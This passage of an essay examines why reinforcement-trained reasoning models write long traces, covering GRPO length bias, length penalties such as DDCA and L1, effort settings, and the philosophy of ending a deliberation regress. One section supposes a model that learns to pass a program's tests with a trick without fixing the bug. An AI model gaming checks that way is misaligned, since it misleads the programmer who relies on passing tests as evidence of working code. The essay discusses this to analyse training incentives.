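1. The model writes a group of responses to one question, and the checker gives each a score R of 1 or 0.
2. Each response gets an advantage, A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group). This is positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones.
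3. The algorithm spreads the advantage evenly over the response, so each token gets a push of A divided by the number of tokens.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that the division in step 3 weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. Suppose a group has a right answer with 500 tokens and a wrong one with 2,000. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong one gets −1.

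| Response | Advantage | Tokens | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1 | 500 | +0.0020 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | 2,000 | −0.0005 |
| The wrong answer, had it stopped at 500 tokens | −1 | 500 | −0.0020 |

If the wrong answer runs for another 1,500 tokens, the penalty on each token falls to a quarter of what it was. Dividing by length has the opposite effect among right answers, because each token of a short one is reinforced more strongly. The bias should therefore mainly lengthen wrong answers.

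Liu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems with GRPO and with a version that omitted the divisions by length and by standard deviation. Responses grew longer with both methods as the model improved. With GRPO, they kept growing after improvement slowed. The altered version limited their length and made wrong answers on the tests much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues also found the division by length in five open-source implementations of an older algorithm, although that algorithm's formula doesn't contain it.

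*Cliff* concludes instead that GRPO makes responses longer only when right answers are longer than wrong ones. Its calculation adds up the pushes on the tokens that continue a response and subtracts the push on the token that ends it. In the example, this gives 498 − 1,998 = −1,500, a strong push towards shorter responses. But the calculation leaves out the division by length. Including it gives 498/500 − 1,998/2,000 = −0.003. Dividing both responses by the same number instead, such as their average length of 1,250, would give −1.2. On this measure, dividing by each response's own length removes almost all of the pressure that would otherwise shorten long wrong answers, but doesn't itself make responses longer.

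The effect may be modest in practice. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it is not very significant in GRPO because the opposing effects of right and wrong responses generally balance, though it matters more in a related algorithm. *R²PO* (2026) reports a small measurement in which wrong answers to grade-school problems grew from 281 to 295 tokens after 100 steps of GRPO, while right answers stayed at about 212. That was early in training, so the difference could have grown later.

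Removing the division also makes the adjustments to the model more variable, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). Developers may therefore have a technical reason to keep a formula that lengthens wrong answers, even though the length itself neither raises the reward nor helps the user.

### One policy for easy and hard problems

Responses also grow longer on problems that a model always solves. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) attributes this to training on hard problems, which makes the model more likely to write words such as "wait" that tend to start another stretch of reasoning. The habit carries over to easy problems because the same model handles both. The paper points out that under GRPO, the easy problems cannot cause the growth directly. If every response in a group is right, every score equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the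 model learns nothing from that question.

This could explain the 85 extra steps about log x² better than the theorem does. It also resembles the case of Samuelson and Swinkels's agent, who uses one coarse rule in situations that call for different ones. More reasoning on hard problems may raise the average reward, and the reward does not penalise extra reasoning on easy ones. A user who asks only easy questions therefore gets extra reasoning she doesn't need.

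On the hardest problems, reasoning models sometimes think too little. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which models wrote longer traces as problems became more complex, up to a point, and then wrote shorter ones despite having plenty of tokens left. The lack of a penalty on length does not predict this. One possible reason is that GRPO also provides no training signal when every response in a group is wrong, so models get little guidance on problems far beyond their ability. Another study they cite found that trace length often depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data rather than on how much computation it requires. A model that relies on this resemblance could reason for a long time on an easy problem and stop early on a hard one.

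Short traces on problems that a model fails don't by themselves show that it should have continued. Stopping early loses reward and fails the user if more steps would have led to a right answer, but it saves the user time if the problem was beyond the model anyway.

An outcome reward can even remove reasoning almost entirely. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about sound recordings and found that its responses under ordinary GRPO shrank to nearly nothing, apparently because it could score well without writing out its reasoning. Long reasoning is therefore common under this kind of training when reasoning helps the model find answers, as in mathematics, but the reward alone does not guarantee it.

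### Habits that come from pretraining

Some of the habits that lengthen reasoning traces are present before a model is rewarded for correct answers. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model, and found that it already wrote things like "wait" and "Aha" and proposed to verify its work. DeepSeek made R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, by applying reinforcement learning directly to this model. As its responses grew longer, R1-Zero began to stop and reconsider its work, and many people took this as a sign that reinforcement learning had taught it to reflect. R1-Zero did reflect more often than the base model, but its reflective responses were not necessarily more accurate.

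Hu and colleagues report similar evidence from inside the models. Models that have only had pretraining show patterns of activity linked to backtracking, and later training seems mostly to change when the model uses them. In pretraining, the outer criterion is how well the model predicts text, much of it written by people. A model can learn from this to write "wait, let me check" where a person might have written it, whether or not a check would improve the answer.

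These habits may still be worth strengthening through reinforcement learning. In one study that Hu and colleagues discuss, models that already tended to verify and backtrack gained much more from reinforcement learning than models that did not. Another study found that reflection rarely changes the final answer when a model is in use, but that training on reflective traces makes the model's first attempt more accurate. A user may therefore benefit from a model that has learned to reflect, even though most of the reflection she pays for only confirms an answer the model already had.

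## Length penalties and effort settings in language models

Training that rewards only correct answers does little to discourage useless reasoning, so some researchers also penalize longer reasoning in the reward. Others let users set how much the model reasons. Both approaches need a figure for how heavily to weigh additional reasoning, and that figure may not match the user's own.

### How a penalty sets the stopping point

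Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, give a simple reward with a length penalty:

reward = 1 − γ × length, if the answer is correct

reward = 0, if the answer is wrong

Length is the number of tokens and γ is the deduction for each one, so γ plays the same role during training as λ. The table applies this deduction to two invented problems. Every 1,000 tokens of reasoning halve the remaining chance of error on the easy problem but reduce it by only a tenth on the hard one. The best length is the one with the highest expected reward.

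| Deduction per 1,000 tokens | Easy problem: best length | Easy problem: accuracy | Hard problem: best length | Hard problem: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6,000 | 98% | 21,000 | 89% |
| 0.05 | 4,000 | 94% | 8,000 | 57% |
| 0.10 | 3,000 | 88% | 4,000 | 34% |

Raising the deduction from 0.01 to 0.10 lowers accuracy by 11 points on the easy problem and 55 on the hard one. Giving up early on hard problems makes sense if saving tokens really matters that much compared with getting a right answer, but a developer who chose γ to shorten the reasoning on easy problems may not have intended it.

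### Why a uniform penalty misfires

Peng and colleagues identify another problem in how GRPO compares responses. Wrong answers score zero, so they pull down the group average that serves as the baseline. Before the division by the standard deviation, a right answer gets

advantage = (1 − s) − γ × (its length − s × average length of the right answers)

where s is the share of the group that is right. Suppose two of eight responses are right, one with 4,000 tokens and one with 6,000. Their average length is 5,000, but the formula compares each with a quarter of that, or 1,250. The 4,000-token answer therefore counts as 2,750 tokens too long, although it is the shorter of the two.

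The harm is probably smaller than this suggests. The low baseline takes the same amount from both right answers, so the reward still favours the shorter one just as strongly. If all the right answers had the same length, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the loss completely.

That division causes a different problem when every response is right, because the rewards then differ only because of length. Suppose two right answers have 400 and 600 tokens. If γ is 0.00001, their rewards are 0.996 and 0.994, and their advantages are +1 and −1. If γ is ten times larger, the rewards are 0.96 and 0.94, but the advantages are still +1 and −1. A tiny deduction therefore pushes the model towards shorter answers as strongly as a larger one does.

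This may explain a result in the same paper that conflicts with Peng and colleagues' expectation that a uniform penalty will be too weak on easy problems. When they trained a small model called DeepScaleR with one, its responses to grade-school problems shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224, and its accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%. On AIME 2025, a much harder competition, accuracy fell less, from 31.1% to 27.5%.

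Their correction, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), scores correctness and length separately. It compares the length of a right answer only with the lengths of other right answers to the same question, then multiplies the result by the share of responses that were right. If a quarter were right, the pressure to be brief has a quarter of its full strength. They trained DeepScaleR and a related model, R1-Distill, on 2,470 competition problems. Both models have 1.5 billion parameters, very small by current standards. The table gives averages over four mathematics tests.

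| Training | R1-Distill: accuracy | R1-Distill: tokens | DeepScaleR: accuracy | DeepScaleR: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 65.0% | 6,612 | 72.5% | 4,522 |
| Reward for correctness only | 68.1% | 6,061 | 72.5% | 4,182 |
| Uniform penalty | 64.6% | 4,747 | 68.3% | 2,981 |
| DDCA | 68.5% | 4,908 | 72.2% | 3,095 |

Compared with training for correctness only, DDCA saved 19% of the tokens for R1-Distill and 26% for DeepScaleR, with almost the same accuracy. The saving of about 60% on grade-school problems in the paper's abstract is for DeepScaleR compared with the original model. R1-Distill saved 28%. Scaling the penalty by difficulty seems to matter on hard problems, since R1-Distill's accuracy on AIME 2025 was 26.5% with it and 21.9% without it, but the gap is uncertain because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems.

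*CARE* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar adjustment during the training of models that answer questions about videos. Its reward favours longer reasoning while the model still fails often, and shorter reasoning once the model has become reliable.

Both methods protect accuracy by penalizing reasoning less when the model has difficulty. A user pays the same for each token whether her question is easy or hard, so the smaller penalty makes sense for her only if right answers to hard questions are worth more. They often will be, but these rewards don't measure that.

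### Where longer reasoning helps

DDCA also relies on the idea that the hardest problems benefit from long reasoning. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found little sign of this in *To Think or Not to Think*. They generated 64 responses to each question in two mathematics tests, using three sizes of the Qwen3 model, and compared longer and shorter responses to the same question. Length made little difference to accuracy on questions that a model got right more than 75% of the time, or at most 25% of the time. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest when a response was about as long as the average correct response or slightly shorter, and it fell when responses were longer or shorter than that.

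If this holds more widely, a user should want short traces both on questions that are easy for the model and on those it will almost certainly fail. But the questions in between made up only 2% to 7% of each test, and for one model on one test there were just 20. The responses also had a limit of 16,384 tokens, so much longer reasoning might still have helped on the hardest questions.

He and colleagues also trained models with a reward that penalized length in both right and wrong answers. The 4-billion-parameter model's responses became shorter at first and then longer again, mainly because its wrong answers grew. The researchers suspect that the length penalty damaged the model's ability to complete a valid solution. When they rewarded length instead, responses got longer, but the extra text became increasingly repetitive later in training.

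Their own method adjusts the reward for length separately for each question. It generates 16 responses and compares the accuracy of the eight shorter ones with that of the eight longer ones. If the shorter half is more accurate, the method penalizes length. If the longer half is more accurate, it rewards length, and if they tie, length has no effect. On four mathematics tests, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 57.4% with about 6,900 tokens, compared with 54.8% and 7,800 tokens under ordinary GRPO.

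The two halves also tie in accuracy when all 16 responses are right, which is when a user has the most to gain from a shorter trace. The method uses length only to improve accuracy and doesn't factor in the user's time or money.

### Asking for a number of tokens

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user set the length. They added an instruction to each training question, such as to think for 2,000 tokens, and used the reward

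reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

A response that is 1,000 tokens longer or shorter than requested loses 0.3 in reward, so the model is penalized for finishing early even if its answer is right. In a variant called L1-Max, the requested length is an upper limit, and a right answer receives more reward if it is below the limit.

The average response length was within about 3% of the requested length on mathematics, but off by 20% to 40% on other subjects. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in these averages, so individual responses could miss by more. The exact-length version was about 1% less accurate than a comparable model without length control, while L1-Max matched that model.

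To set a token budget well, a user has to know how hard her problem is as well as what her time is worth. In the example with two problems, a user who values the time taken by 1,000 tokens at 0.05 should ask for about 4,000 tokens on the easy problem and 8,000 on the hard one, but she may not know which kind she has. Choosing the budget is a decision about how long to think, so this method passes part of the regress to her.

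A request for brevity can also change the kind of reasoning a model does. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to label the sentences in reasoning traces by function. Checking made up 11.4% of the tokens in R1-Distill's traces but only 7.0% in L1's, while analysis of the problem fell from 26.9% to 18.3%. Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette's method cut traces by almost half and kept both shares close to the original. L1 cut them by three quarters, but it started from DeepScaleR, which had more training than R1-Distill, so length control may not account for the whole difference. Still, a user who expects the same reasoning without the padding may lose some of the checks, which matters most when a mistake would have serious consequences.

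### Deciding whether to reason at all

Some models choose whether to write a reasoning trace. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes models that pick from a list of options, for example to decide whether a company's policy requires it to approve or deny a request.

1. The model gives each option a probability without any written reasoning.
2. If the highest probability is at least 0.9, it returns that answer.
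3. Otherwise, it writes up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning and estimates the probabilities again.
4. The final answer gives the new estimate a weight of 75% and the original one 25%.

Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 7,800 questions from a benchmark they had built. The largest model answered 39% of the questions directly and was right on 96% of those. On the rest, reasoning raised its accuracy from 57% to 93%, correcting 1,783 errors and introducing 94.

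This is close to the monitor that Icard proposed, a reflex that takes little computation and decides between thinking and acting. It works well here, but choosing a threshold of 0.9 also involves a judgement about how much errors matter. The model was wrong on 4% of the questions it answered without reasoning. That may be fine for someone sorting routine emails, but someone approving payments might want the model to reason unless it is 99% sure. The developers have released the model and its code, so a user with the technical skill could change the threshold.

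### Effort settings in late 2026

Commercial developers offer a simpler control. Anthropic's *Effort*, part of its Claude documentation, lists five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Not every model has all five. Most default to high, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium. Anthropic calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". It affects reasoning, tool use and the answer, and at low effort a model may skip reasoning on simple problems.

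According to Anthropic's documentation, Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to stop early or skip a check in long tasks. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic warns that max effort adds significant cost on most workloads for relatively small gains, and can lead to overthinking on some tasks. The same level can also produce different amounts of reasoning in different models, so Anthropic advises customers to test the levels on their own tasks each time they switch models.

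OpenAI has a similar setting for its GPT models, with values that can range from "none" to "max". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels for that model, from "low" to "max". For the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI sets the default at "medium", and of the two, only Terra offers "none".

Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the system writes the chosen level into the prompt, and Claude then determines for each request whether to reason and how much. L1 also receives its budget through the prompt. Neither of these Anthropic guides explains how the company trained its models to respond to the levels. It could have used a different length penalty for each level, or examples of reasoning of different lengths. Both are guesses, as is any claim about what length penalty a given level corresponds to.

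### Whose price the model uses

The people who train a model need a way to trade accuracy against length. Peng and colleagues rank methods by a score in which losing 1% of the original accuracy cancels out a 5% reduction in tokens. This score is reasonable for comparing methods on mathematics tests, but it doesn't measure how much a mistake would matter to a particular user.

At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, 1,000 tokens cost 5 cents. If a right answer is worth $1 to a user, her price of thinking is 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, as in the middle row of the first table. If it is worth $5, her price is 0.01. Suppose a model trained with a deduction of 0.05 stops after 8,000 tokens on the hard problem. A user who values the answer at $5 gets an average benefit of about $2.45 after paying for the tokens. If the model had continued to 21,000 tokens, her average benefit after token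 costs would have been about $3.40. This counts only money, and a user in a hurry might still prefer the shorter trace.

The provider's incentives depend on how it charges. Anthropic bills reasoning as output, including reasoning that the user sees only in summary or not at all. If a company earns more from each token than it spends producing it, extra reasoning can be profitable even when it isn't worth the price to the user. Under a flat subscription, the same reasoning would only add to the company's costs. These incentives are inferred from how companies charge, and they aren't evidence that any company has set its levels to earn more. Anthropic's advice to use lower levels wherever quality doesn't suffer, and its medium default for Opus 5.5, suggest that it isn't simply trying to sell as many tokens as possible.

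An effort setting lets the user correct some of this mismatch. A company that sends a model thousands of similar requests can try each level, check the answers, and keep the level that gives the best value. A person who asks once about a clause in her lease can't make that comparison, and she may not know whether the answer is right, let alone whether more reasoning would have improved it. If she leaves the setting alone, she gets a default that someone else chose with other people's questions in mind.

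### A faster route to the wrong answer

Length penalties and effort settings change how much a model reasons, but not what counts as success in training. Suppose training rewards a model for changing a program so that its tests pass, but the programmer who will use the model wants it to fix the underlying bug. A proper fix takes 6,000 tokens of reasoning, and a trick that passes the tests without fixing the bug takes 1,000. Without a penalty, both earn 1. With a deduction of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, the fix earns 0.70 and the trick earns 0.95, so the penalty favours the trick. It would favour the fix only if the fix happened to take less reasoning. A higher effort setting wouldn't reliably help either, because the model might use the extra reasoning to find a better trick.

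## Does ending the regress from outside bring in an outside goal?

A programmer has a clear complaint if her model learned to pass tests instead of fixing bugs, because training rewarded something she did not want. It is less clear that a person can make the same complaint about her own habits of thought. The argument that she can goes like this:

1. A finite agent does not choose the whole of her deliberation policy by deliberating.
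2. Where the part she did not choose works well, a process outside her deliberation selected it.
3. That process selected it by its own criterion.
4. The criterion differs from her goals.
5. Some of her thinking therefore follows a standard that is not hers.
6. If she tries to correct this by thinking, she relies on the same policy.

The regress supports the first premise well. The third premise is true almost by definition, though it covers only what the process favoured, not by-products. The rest of the argument is weaker than it looks.

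### A fixed part that can change

The regress shows that an agent always follows some rule she is not examining at the time, but this is compatible with her being able to examine each rule at some time. Similarly, a night watchman can inspect every room in a building, though he can watch only one at a time.

An agent with Icard's think-or-act monitor can ask whether a problem is worth thinking about, but by then the monitor has already started her thinking, so her answer can only affect what happens next. The next day she can ask what made her stop, but some other cue will determine how long she spends on that question. The first premise is therefore true at every moment, because some part of her deliberation is always unchosen, but that part can change over the years.

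### Learning from one's own successes

A rule picked at random would rarely end deliberation at a useful point, so a fixed rule that works well needs an explanation. An outside process may have selected it, or the agent may have learned it. Icard describes search programs that sort computations into types by easily detected features, then learn from experience how much each type helps. One such program, by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, searched for moves in the board game Othello thirteen times more efficiently than a standard method.

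This learning happens outside any single act of deliberation, but its measure of success is the game the program is playing. A chess player may likewise learn from her wins and losses which positions deserve a long look. Her stopping rule then comes from outside her deliberation but still serves her own goal. But learning needs some signal of success, and that signal may be a poor guide to what she wants. For example, relief can reward worrying even when the worrying did no good.

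The phrase "works well" in the second premise is also ambiguous. It could mean that people stop thinking at sensible times by their own standards, which they mostly seem to do. For example, hardly anyone spends a week choosing a sandwich. If that success is the reason to believe that selection shaped the policy, then selection must have favoured much of what people want, which counts against a large difference between the criteria. If "works well" instead means that the policy increased fitness, this problem disappears, but the premise then needs evidence about what helped people's ancestors to reproduce, and such evidence is scarce.

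### Different criteria, the same amount of thought

The same policy can be best under two different criteria. In the invented example where each thinking step halves the remaining chance of error, six steps are best for any penalty per step between about 0.008 and 0.016. An agent whose own penalty is 0.015 therefore loses nothing by inheriting a policy that is best for a penalty of 0.008.

Small disagreements also do little harm. If each step of thinking is a burden of 0.02 to her and she inherits a policy that assumes 0.01, she takes six steps when five would be best and nets 0.864 instead of 0.869, a loss of half a percent. The loss reached a third in the earlier case only because the two burdens differed by a factor of ten. Only the ratio of burden to benefit matters, so an agent who minds thinking ten times as much and cares ten times as much about right answers should think for exactly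 as long as the outer criterion recommends.

This reply works best when the disagreement is about how long to think, and is less reassuring when the policy determines what to think about. The woman who stops comparing job offers once she has compared salaries may miss most of what she cares about, even if she spends exactly the right amount of time on the decision.

### Where a habit came from and what it does now

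Whether a habit serves someone depends on its effects, not on the history that explains why she has it. Designers judge a strategy by their own aims, but Icard notes that someone assessing a person asks whether another strategy would have been better by that person's own standards. A stopping rule that meets the designers' aims can do well or badly by her standards. The fifth premise concerns only where the rule came from, so without evidence about the rule's present effects, it gives her no grounds for complaint.

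A person's goals also have an evolutionary history. A woman who resents checking every noise downstairs may want a quiet evening, but a liking for rest probably helped her ancestors as much as vigilance did, so the conflict may be between two products of natural selection. If so, it is misleading to call the vigilance an outside influence and the wish for quiet her own.

Natural selection makes a habit of thought serve a desire only if their agreement improved fitness. So an agent like Rayo and Robson's, who wants food for its own sake, could still get less of what she wants from a policy that allocates her thinking by its effect on her offspring. Learning that selection also produced her taste for food would not make up for that loss.

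It is harder to explain why she should side with the desire instead of the habit. She might say that she endorses the desire on reflection, but she reflects with inherited habits. In some cases there may be no fact about whether the desire or the habit is really hers. This reply does not work for a language model in use, because the user's aims do not come from the model's training.

### Revising a policy from within

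An agent can improve her policy even if inherited influences shaped her starting point. Suppose again that each step of thinking halves her chance of error, that she herself counts each step as a loss of 0.1, and that she has inherited a habit of taking six steps. Occasionally she tries stopping one step sooner, and she keeps the change if she does better.

| Steps | Chance of a right answer | Net by her own measure | Questions needed at each length to confirm the gain |
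|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (inherited) | 98.4% | 0.384 | – |
| 5 | 96.9% | 0.469 | 26 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 0.538 | 75 |
| 3 | 87.5% | **0.575** | 478 |

She settles on three steps because a further cut would lower her net result. The last column shows how many questions she must answer at both the old and new lengths before the expected gain is twice its standard error. The largest gain takes the fewest questions to confirm, so she can correct most of a bad policy long before she can correct the rest.

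A doctor who soon learns whether her diagnoses were right could collect that much evidence, but nobody chooses between job offers 26 times at each length. The agent must also use her own measure. If she counted only right answers, each change would look like a mistake, and she would go back to six steps or try seven.

She relies on the inherited policy while she revises it (the sixth premise), but that need not spoil the revision. If the policy makes her think for too long, she will also take too long over the review, but she can still reach the right conclusion. A fault in the policy is more dangerous when it keeps her from starting the review or biases her conclusion. Someone who feels disloyal even considering what she gives up for a friend may never ask whether that feeling serves her.

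Other people can help here, because their criticism does not depend on her noticing the problem. Icard argues that praising good reasoning and criticizing bad reasoning can improve what a person does next time, even if that person could not have done better at the time. Her critics have inherited habits too, but they need not share her blind spot.

### Judging each level separately

Whether an inherited stopping point serves someone's goals is a separate question from whether it is rational for her to stop there. Thorstad approaches the question of rationality through a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. There is good evidence that people who make this mistake know they might be wrong.

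Someone who bets on 10 cents without checking might still be right not to check. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so a good checking policy lets some errors through. Herbert Simon calls behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. If that standard extends to decisions about when to check, a bet on 10 cents that results from a sensible checking policy is rational. Thorstad finds this implausible and proposes to judge each level separately. On this view, the bet and the reasoning that led to it were irrational, but the decision not to check may have been rational. The test at each level is whether another option would have had greater expected value.

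On this view, the regress does no harm because each level is a separate question, and nobody has to answer all of them at once. People may face only the first few. If anyone did face a question twelve levels up, the rational response would probably be to do nothing. Thorstad also cites an increasingly popular view that people mostly decide how to think by attending to feelings they have while thinking, such as a sense that an answer is right. This takes much less work than forming beliefs about their own reasoning.

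Jon Elster suggested that an agent should stop at some level and take an option that is good enough. Thorstad objects that acting without further thought does not guarantee a good enough result, and that deciding what counts as good enough can itself require deliberation.

Level separation explains why stopping can be rational: more thought would not be worth having at that point. An agent can meet this standard without knowing that she does, which keeps the regress from returning. But the standard may give her little guidance. Icard compares a similar problem to entering a maze for the first time. In one sense the person should walk straight to the goal, but that advice is useless if she doesn't know the way. Telling her to try the leftmost path first and turn back when necessary would help more.

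The view also leaves open whose goals the stopping point serves, because expected value depends on how value is measured. If selection set the strength of the feelings that prompt people to check, those feelings might promote fitness without serving the person's own goals well.

Harm from thinking too little is not enough to show that a person's deliberation policy serves an outside goal. In one of Thorstad's examples, a mother busy finding money for food and bills gives too little thought to a loan, cannot repay it, and loses her home. Given how much else she had to think about, she may have divided her attention in the way that best served her own goals.

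### Rules that apply to people who doubt them

A different regress begins with doubt about what rationality requires. Suppose the woman with two job offers thinks there is a 60% chance that only her own enjoyment matters and a 40% chance that helping others matters more. On the first view, job A is worth 10 and job B is worth 6. On the second, A is worth nothing and B is worth 8. She could follow the view she finds more probable and take A. Or she could weight each view by its probability, which gives 6 for A (0.6 × 10) and 6.8 for B (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 8), and take B. If she is unsure which of these rules is right, she seems to need a third rule for choosing between them, and a fourth if she doubts the third.

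Internalists hold that a rule of rationality applies only to someone who is confident enough in the rule or in what it recommends. Externalists hold that at least one rule applies to everyone, whatever they believe. Tarsney argues in *Metanormative Regress* that the regress favours externalism. If internalism were true, a person with doubts at every level could never rationally do anything, which seems absurd. A further argument is that any general theory of rationality applies even to people who reject it, unless nobody can be wrong about what is rational.

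Tarsney considers two replies. Philip Trammell has proved that the disagreements disappear at high enough levels under certain assumptions, but those assumptions exclude some familiar rules, including following the most probable theory. Andrew Sepielli suggests that doubt may matter less when it is not conscious. A guitarist can play a familiar chord without wondering about the strings, though she would not bet her life on being right about them. But Sepielli concedes that this explains how people manage to act, not why the risk is reasonable. Similarly, evolution may have determined when people feel doubt, and so when they stop, without making it rational to stop there.

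In Tarsney's own solution, enkratic externalism, the rule for everyone is to act on their beliefs about what they have reason to do. In the version he works with, this means choosing the option with the highest expected value across the views they find possible. The woman should take job B even if she doubts this way of averaging, and she does not need a third rule.

This explains why she can act rationally without settling every doubt about rationality. It does not determine how long she should think about the jobs, since the regress argument first concerns agents who reason instantly and without effort. Tarsney argues that externalism must then be true of ordinary people too, but that does not establish how much weight to give the time and effort that thinking takes.

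Enkratic externalism is also the clearest case against inferring that ending the regress from outside brings in an outside goal. Its rule applies to an agent whether or not she accepts it, but it directs her according to her own beliefs about her reasons. However, the rule is a standard rather than a mechanism, so her inherited habits may depart from it. Selection may also have influenced her beliefs about what she has reason to do.

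Lin holds that stopping is justified once thinking more about how to decide is no longer clearly better than one of the available acts. Tarsney classes this view as another form of externalism, based on adaptive rationality, the idea that a rule of thought is rational if it suits its environment. The view can explain why it is rational for someone to stop even if she has never thought about her stopping rule. But a rule suits an environment only for some purpose. If that purpose is reproduction, she may stop at the right point by that standard and still have good reason to regret it.

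Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, proposes that every decision is forced, because a person must either decide now or choose to keep deliberating. His advice is "when forced, do your best", but what counts as a person's best depends on their goals.

### The argument that survives

These accounts give no reason to think that an outside end to the regress always brings in an outside goal. A narrower argument survives. A finite agent always relies on some rule that she is not examining, and that rule will make her think about the wrong things, or for the wrong length of time, by her own standard if three conditions hold:

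1. A process with a different criterion favoured the rule because of what it did for that criterion.
2. On the questions she actually faces, the two criteria call for different thinking, and the difference is large enough to matter to her.
3. She has had too little feedback in terms of her own goals to correct the rule, or the rule keeps her from seeking or using that feedback.

In this version, her goals can be as inherited as her habits, and learning can correct her policy when she gets the right feedback. To show that the criteria diverge, researchers would also need evidence that the conflict already existed in the environment that shaped the habit.
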